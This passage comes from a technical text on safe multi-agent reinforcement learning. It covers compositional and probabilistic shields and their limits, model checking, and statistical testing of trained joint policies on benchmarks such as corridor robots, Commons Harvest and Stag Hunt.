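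Brorholt and colleagues use this idea, called assume-guarantee reasoning, to build a separate shield for each agent. Their main example is a line of cars, each of which must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car in front. A car cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind may ram it and leave it unable to move. Its shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not crash into it, which that car's own shield guarantees. The agents have a fixed order, and each may rely only on guarantees from earlier agents, which prevents circular reasoning.

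For three cars, two of them controlled by agents, the researchers stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For ten cars and the original maximum distance, one shield that all nine agents could use took 6.5 seconds to compute. For a chemical plant with ten production units and about 3.5 billion joint actions, the separate shields took less than a second.

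These shields can also reduce non-stationarity. Because the shields rule out crashes from behind, each car's experience depends only on the cars ahead. The agents can therefore learn one at a time from front to back, so the policies of the cars ahead stay fixed while each car learns. Brorholt and colleagues call this cascading learning. It doesn't work when two agents depend on each other, as the corridor robots do.

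In the ten-car test, cascading learning with shields reached a cost of 26,435, where a lower cost means the cars drove closer together. The best unshielded MAPPO policy reached 16,854, but its cars drove so close that they risked crashing. The researchers had repeatedly doubled MAPPO's safety penalty, from 100 to 1,600, and stopped when safety began to get worse. In the chemical plant, cascading learning was safe and had a lower cost than MAPPO, 172 against 291.

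Brorholt and colleagues wrote their promises by hand. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) search for suitable promises automatically in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A contract gives each agent one safety formula to obey, and together these formulas must imply the team's formula. The method checks all the promises in a group of agents at once, so the agents can rely on each other without a fixed order.

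They illustrate the benefit with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only (1, 1) is unsafe and the team earns most from (1, 0). If each agent's choice must be safe whatever the other chooses, only (0, 0) is allowed. Melcer and colleagues' algorithm may allow (1, 0) or block it, depending on which agent it considers first. A contract in which agent 2 always chooses 0 lets agent 1 safely choose 1. During training, the method tries different contracts and favours those that earn the team more, much as LOTaD chooses between divisions of a task. It checks every contract for safety beforehand, so trying a bad one reduces the team's reward without making its actions unsafe.

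### Accepting some risk

Sometimes no policy can rule out a violation, for example because brakes occasionally fail. A probabilistic shield allows an action if, after taking it, the agent could still keep the probability of a violation within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε. To compute the shield, the designer needs a model with transition probabilities. The computation time is proportional to the number of states, actions and steps, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

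Koenighofer and colleagues tested such shields with one drone delivering a parcel between buildings, where wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course. The tests used a 20-step lookahead and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0, the drone took a long detour around a building. With the other two, it flew between the buildings but kept further from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with a threshold of 0 or no shield.

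The threshold does not limit the risk of a whole run, because the shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken. If an agent takes a 3 per cent risk at each of 20 steps, and could always have chosen a safe action instead, a shield with ε = 0.03 allows every one. The probability of a violation over the 20 steps is then 46 per cent.

A shield's risk estimates can also become wrong as other agents learn. For example, A's shield may assume that B enters the corridor 2 per cent of the time, and B may then learn to enter half the time. An absolute shield that accounts for every move B can make avoids this problem, but it may be too strict to let A cross.

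### Wrong models and hidden mistakes

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If the corridor model assumes that robots stop immediately but they roll one more cell, the shield lets both drive on at distance 3 and they crash. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before getting them right. The labels can also be wrong. If the camera misses an obstacle, the shield can't block a collision with it.

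In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis propose learning the shield itself when the designer has neither a model nor a specification. The agents need other protection until the shield has learned which actions are dangerous.

Shields can also hide mistakes in what agents have learned. Suppose A keeps trying to drive into B, and the shield makes it stay each time. If A isn't penalised, it has little reason to stop trying, and it will crash if someone removes the shield. Melcer and colleagues address this by training the agent on two records after each correction, one with the action the shield substituted and one that penalises the original choice. But they tested their agents with the same shields they had used in training, so the results don't show how safely the agents would behave without shields. With a pre-shield, an agent never tries the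 forbidden actions and may never learn that they are bad.

### Safe robots that never arrive

If both corridor robots drive in at once, they meet in the middle after two steps. If the shield replaces every unsafe move with "stay" and both robots keep trying to advance, they stand there until the episode ends. They satisfy G ¬c, but neither crosses. Melcer and colleagues require their shields to be free of deadlock, meaning that the agents always have at least one allowed action, but waiting forever meets that requirement. Promises can fail in the same way, because if A never sets off, B waits in its bay indefinitely.

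A shield cannot simply enforce F a as well, because F a is a liveness property and no single action violates it. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that a shield that forces progress may step in too early, since the agent might have made it by itself later.

The shield can keep success possible, for instance by stopping a drone from draining its battery before it arrives. This is enough if the agent keeps exploring and eventually tries every allowed action. The shield does not resolve a standoff between robots that have stopped exploring, because success is still possible as long as one of them could back out.

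A deadline, such as having both robots across by step 20, turns the goal into a safety property. From the standoff in the middle, the robots need eight more steps: three for one to back out with the other following it into the bay, and five for the first to cross. A central shield would therefore have to make one robot start backing out by step 12. The shield needs a model that includes the robots' positions and the time, and its guarantee is absolute only if nothing can delay the robots.

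Shielding has a limited effect on convergence. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a single agent with a fixed shield still faces a Markov decision process, so the usual convergence results apply. With several agents, the shield produces another Markov game, so non-stationarity remains. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found that rewards levelled off with shields in their experiments, but they do not prove convergence.

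The shield changes which joint policies are stable. With a collision penalty of 1, driving in together was the only equilibrium of the two-plan corridor game. If the shield instead holds both robots in the middle, each scores −20 and would do better to wait, so driving in together is no longer an equilibrium. But robots that always switch to the best reply to the other's last plan still alternate between both going and both waiting, so they never cross, even though they no longer collide.

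## Testing the trained agents

Shielded robots can satisfy "never collide" without ever crossing. The designer therefore still has to test whether the finished joint policy meets each specification often enough and, separately, whether any agent would gain by changing its own policy. Corridor robots that each toss a coin once are at an equilibrium, so neither would gain by changing its policy alone, but they succeed in only half their runs. At the narrow gate, two robots both meet their thresholds of 0.5 if one gives way and the other goes on, but the one that gives way would do better to go on too.

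### Calculating the probability from a model

Once training has stopped and the policies no longer change, only chance decides what happens next. The game is then a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) uses this fact for agents that move one at a time, and Hammond and colleagues define the satisfaction probability through the same kind of chain when agents move simultaneously. If the designer has a complete model of the game, a model checker such as PRISM can combine the chain with the specification's automaton and solve

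x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) x(s′)

for every state s. Here x(s) is the probability of meeting the specification from s. It is 1 where success is certain and 0 where success is impossible.

For example, suppose the coin-tossing robots toss again whenever both wait. In each round, there is a ½ chance that exactly one goes and they succeed, a ¼ chance that both go and collide, and a ¼ chance that both wait and toss again. The probability x that they eventually succeed is therefore x = ½ + ¼x, which gives x = ⅔. With a limit of three rounds, the probability is 0.656. Neither figure has sampling error, and the first covers runs of unlimited length.

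Classical model checking, which ignores probabilities, explores every possible execution and returns a counterexample if one violates the specification. Manganaris and colleagues contrast this with falsification, which only searches for a violation. Falsification can find mistakes in large systems, but it cannot prove that a system has none.

The main obstacle to model checking is the number of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) checked single trained agents with Storm, another model checker, on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Checking an agent in the game Crazy Climber, with 40,960 states, took 1,313 seconds. Without the trained policy, the same states took 0.4 seconds, so nearly all the time must have been spent working out what the policy does in each state. At that rate, the product game for five corridor robots, with up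 to 5.4 million states, would take two days, and the one for ten robots would take more than 1,000 years. PRISM, which Hammond and colleagues used to check Almanac, failed to finish in a quarter of their settings.

The Crazy Climber results also show that testers must check a policy in the form in which it will run. A deterministic version of the policy had a collision probability of 0.0, while the version that chose actions at random had a probability of 1.0.

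### What a sample of runs can show

Without a model, the tester has to run the agents and count successes, which cannot establish an "always" requirement over an infinite run. Suppose the robots complete 1,000 test runs of 1,000 steps each with no collision. If the risk is the same at every step, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it is below about 3 in a million, which means at most a 0.3 per cent chance of a collision over the next 1,000 steps. But the test cannot rule out a smaller risk, and over an infinite run any such risk would make a collision certain, as it did for the parked robot. A better simulator doesn't remove the difficulty, because Yang and colleagues prove their impossibility result even for algorithms that can sample any state and action they like.

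With a time limit, every run gives a definite verdict. Adalat and colleagues run the finished joint policy for n new episodes and record the fraction p̂ that satisfy the formula. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability p lies within

ρ = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of p̂ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ρ = √(3.689/2,000), or 0.043. The number of agents and the size of the game make no difference. Precision is expensive, though. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) rearranges the inequality to give the number of episodes for a chosen ρ, and a half-width of 0.01 needs 18,445.

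The policy must be tested on episodes that were not used to choose it, because choosing a policy by its test results makes it look better than it is. If ten policies all have a true probability of 0.8 of meeting the objective and each runs for 1,000 episodes, the best of them will typically score about 0.82.

A claim about several specifications at once needs wider intervals, because each interval has its own chance of being wrong. For m specifications, the tester can keep the total error probability within δ by allowing each interval δ/m, which changes the half-width to √(ln(2m/δ)/(2n)). With three specifications, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this is 0.049. The tester can judge all three on the same episodes, because the sum of the error probabilities bounds the total even if the verdicts are not independent.

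Hoeffding's interval is wider than necessary, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, always lies inside Hoeffding's. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 episodes, Hoeffding's lower limit is 0.957 and Clopper–Pearson's is 0.996.

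### Certified, refuted or undecided

A requirement might be that φ hold with probability at least 0.9. The test certifies this requirement if the whole interval is at or above 0.9, refutes it if the whole interval is below 0.9, and leaves it undecided otherwise.

| Successes in 1,000 episodes | 95 per cent interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 0.907 to 0.993 | Certified |
| 920 | 0.877 to 0.963 | Undecided |
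| 850 | 0.807 to 0.893 | Refuted |

More episodes may settle an undecided result, which is not a failure. But the tester should choose the number of episodes beforehand, because adding episodes until the lower limit passes 0.9 makes a false certificate more likely.

If the true probability is exactly 0.9, the requirement holds, but the test cannot reliably confirm it because the interval narrows around the threshold. A policy with a true probability of 0.91 needs more than 18,000 episodes before the half-width is as small as its margin of 0.01. Adalat and colleagues therefore consider it useful if some joint policy can meet every threshold with a margin. A designer who needs 0.9 would do well to train for 0.95.

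### Searching for profitable deviations

Exploitability, the largest gain available to any one agent, is hard to calculate in a large game. Adalat and colleagues estimate a related quantity, which they call approximate NashConv. With the others frozen, they retrain each agent in turn from its current policy, using the same algorithm and a fixed budget, and add up the gains:

score = Σ max(0, ûᵢ after retraining − ûᵢ before).

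Here ûᵢ is agent i's estimated satisfaction probability. If the score is above 0.05, training of the original joint policy continues for up to 25 per cent longer.

Exact NashConv is the sum of each agent's largest possible gain, so it is at least as large as exploitability and at most n times as large for n agents. If two agents could each gain at most 0.03, NashConv is 0.06, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.05 even though neither agent's gain does.

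A low score suggests stability but does not prove it, because the search may miss a better policy. In Coins, a game in which two players collect coloured coins, the search lasted only 1,536 steps, or six full-length episodes.

Sampling error is also large. In three of the eight benchmark games, the researchers measured each gain on only 32 episodes. They calculated that the 95 per cent confidence interval has a half-width of 0.52 for two agents and 0.56 for four, more than ten times the tolerance. Reducing the half-width to 0.05 for two agents would take about 3,500 episodes. Even then, the search could have missed something.

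### Results on eight benchmarks

Adalat and colleagues tested their method on eight games. In the four pursuit games, a guard faces one or two intruders on a slippery grid. In the "goal" versions, each intruder's specification requires that the goal be reached without any collision, and the guard must keep it from being reached. In the "capture" versions, the guard must touch an intruder, while the intruders must avoid the guard and all collisions. In Coins, each player must collect a coin of their own colour before one of the other colour. In Territory, each player must be the first to claim a resource. Stag Hunt uses the "Sustained Stag" formula. In Commons Harvest, four players must each collect an apple and never be hit by a beam.

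For each game, the researchers trained several algorithms with five seeds and selected the algorithm and agent with the highest average satisfaction. They then tested the selected policies on 1,000 new episodes per seed. The table gives averages over the seeds, with each agent's threshold in brackets.

| Game | Selected agent | Interval for selected agent | Other agents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
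| Goal, one intruder | Guard 0.979 (0.1) | 0.936 to 0.993 | Intruder 0.020 (0.75) | 0.000 |
| Capture, one intruder | Intruder 1.000 (0.5) | 0.957 to 1.000 | Guard 0.000 (0.3) | 0.000 |
| Goal, two intruders | Intruder 0.975 (0.1) | 0.932 to 0.993 | Intruder 0.975 (0.1), guard 0.011 (0.5) | 0.008 |
| Capture, two intruders | Intruder 0.969 (0.8) | 0.926 to 0.998 | Intruder 0.969 (0.8), guard 0.030 (0.05) | 0.002 |
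| Coins | Player 1: 0.503 (0.4) | 0.460 to 0.546 | Player 0: 0.507 (0.4) | 0.044 |
| Stag Hunt | Player 1: 1.000 (0.9) | 0.957 to 1.000 | Player 0: 1.000 (0.9) | 0.000 |
| Commons Harvest | Player 0: 0.817 (0.8) | 0.774 to 0.860 | 0.608 (0.7), 0.001 (0.3), 0.005 (0.2) | 0.206 |
| Territory | Player 0: 0.923 (0.25) | 0.880 to 0.944 | Player 1: 0.054 (0.2) | 0.031 |

Stag Hunt was the clearest success. Both players met their thresholds with every seed, and the satisfaction results also establish stability. The joint lower limit is 0.953 and no probability can exceed 1, so, with 95 per cent confidence, neither player can gain more than about 0.047 by deviating. That is within the tolerance, regardless of what the search found. But the game is small, the players share a goal, and they trained for about 25,000 episodes, compared with about 200 in Commons Harvest.

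In Commons Harvest, the average interval for player 0 includes the threshold of 0.8, so it does not certify the requirement. The results also differed between seeds. Player 0 passed in three of the five seeds, even with the wider intervals for four agents, so its success rate in those three was at least 0.85. For the overall average to be 0.817, the other two must have averaged at most about 0.77.

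The score of 0.206 is well above the tolerance, so the policies fail the paper's stability test. Since the score is a total for four agents, the largest single gain must have averaged at least 0.0515. Part of this may be noise, because the score includes lucky gains but not losses. A rough calculation suggests that with 32 episodes, chance alone could produce a score of up to about 0.1, so the true gain is uncertain.

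Coins and Stag Hunt were the only games in which every agent met its threshold with all five seeds. In the other games, the selected agents' results make overall performance look better than it was. In the pursuit games, the guard and the intruders have opposing goals, so one side tends to do well when the other does badly, and selecting the best agent picks the winner. This is valid for rational synthesis, which concerns one chosen agent, but it doesn't show that all the agents can achieve their goals together.

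How much a pass shows also depends on the threshold. In Coins, both players passed a threshold of 0.4 by succeeding about half the time, but a player that ignored colour would do about as well if the two colours are equally common.

The stability score is misleading for Capture with one intruder, where the trained policies got a perfect score but are not stable at a tolerance of 0.05. Adalat and colleagues calculated that the guard's best policy succeeds with a probability of about 0.13 even against the intruder that is hardest to catch. The trained guard's success rate was 0.000, so it could gain about 0.13 by changing its policy, but the search found no gain. A guard that never catches anyone gets no reward, so the retraining probably had nothing to learn from.

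The results for Territory show why a tester should look at each seed separately. Player 1's success rate averaged 0.054 across the five seeds, but it met its threshold of 0.2 with one of them. It must have succeeded in about a quarter of the episodes with that seed and almost never with the others.

The researchers also trained agents with hand-written rewards, using the same types of algorithm and five seeds. They judged these agents by how often they satisfied the formula in 1,000 new episodes per seed. The paper shows the best result for each game in a plot, not a table. It treats the comparison as secondary because the rewards have different equilibria.

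In the "goal" games, an intruder's reward is 1 point for reaching the goal and minus 1 for a collision. An intruder that reaches the goal in 60 per cent of runs and collides once before reaching it in the rest averages 0.2. One that reaches the goal in 30 per cent of runs and never collides averages 0.3. The second intruder earns the higher reward, although the first satisfies the formula twice as often. A lower success rate with hand-written rewards may therefore mean only that the agents learned to maximise those rewards.

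### Tests outside the formula

A satisfaction probability is only as accurate as the labels used to compute it, so a tester should check the labels against what happened in a sample of episodes. Suppose the corridor robots succeed in 950 of 1,000 episodes, which gives a lower confidence limit of 0.907 on their probability of success. The tester watches 200 randomly chosen episodes and agrees with every verdict. With 95 per cent confidence, up to 1.5 per cent of all verdicts could still be wrong. If all of those were false successes, the limit would fall to 0.892, below the required 0.9. If the tester watched 500 episodes and still agreed with every verdict, the limit would be 0.901.

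The result also applies only to agents that stay with the partners they had in the test. An easy way to try new partners is to mix agents from different seeds. In the corridor, A may learn to go first under one seed, and B may learn to go first under another. Each original pair always succeeds, but when A from the first seed is paired with B from the second, they drive in together and collide. In a two-agent task, five seeds give 25 pairings, 20 of them new.

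Manganaris and colleagues note that learned robot policies generalise poorly beyond their training conditions, so changes in the environment need their own tests. In the pursuit games, a tester could vary how often the players slip. If a model exists, some of these tests can be done by calculation. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) show in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that Storm supports models in which each transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. For example, if robots have to brake five times in a run and the brakes fail between 1 and 3 per cent of the time, the probability of a run without a failure is between 0.86 and 0.95. A tester who assumed a failure rate of 1 per cent would conclude that the robots meet a threshold of 0.9, although they would miss it if the rate were 3 per cent.

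The designer needs to train with several seeds to learn whether the training method is reliable, and not just whether one set of policies works. If training succeeds with all five of five seeds, the designer can be 95 per cent confident only that the method succeeds with at least 55 per cent of seeds. One seed is enough if the designer will deploy the tested set of policies and nobody retrains the agents afterwards.

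Finally, the tester has to measure effects on people and agents that the specification leaves out. Delivery robots may satisfy every formula while blocking a doorway, so the tester should record how long people wait to get through. In Commons Harvest, no formula protects the orchard. If all four players collect an apple safely and then strip the trees, the run still counts as a success for each of them, and the tester would discover the damage only by counting the remaining apples.
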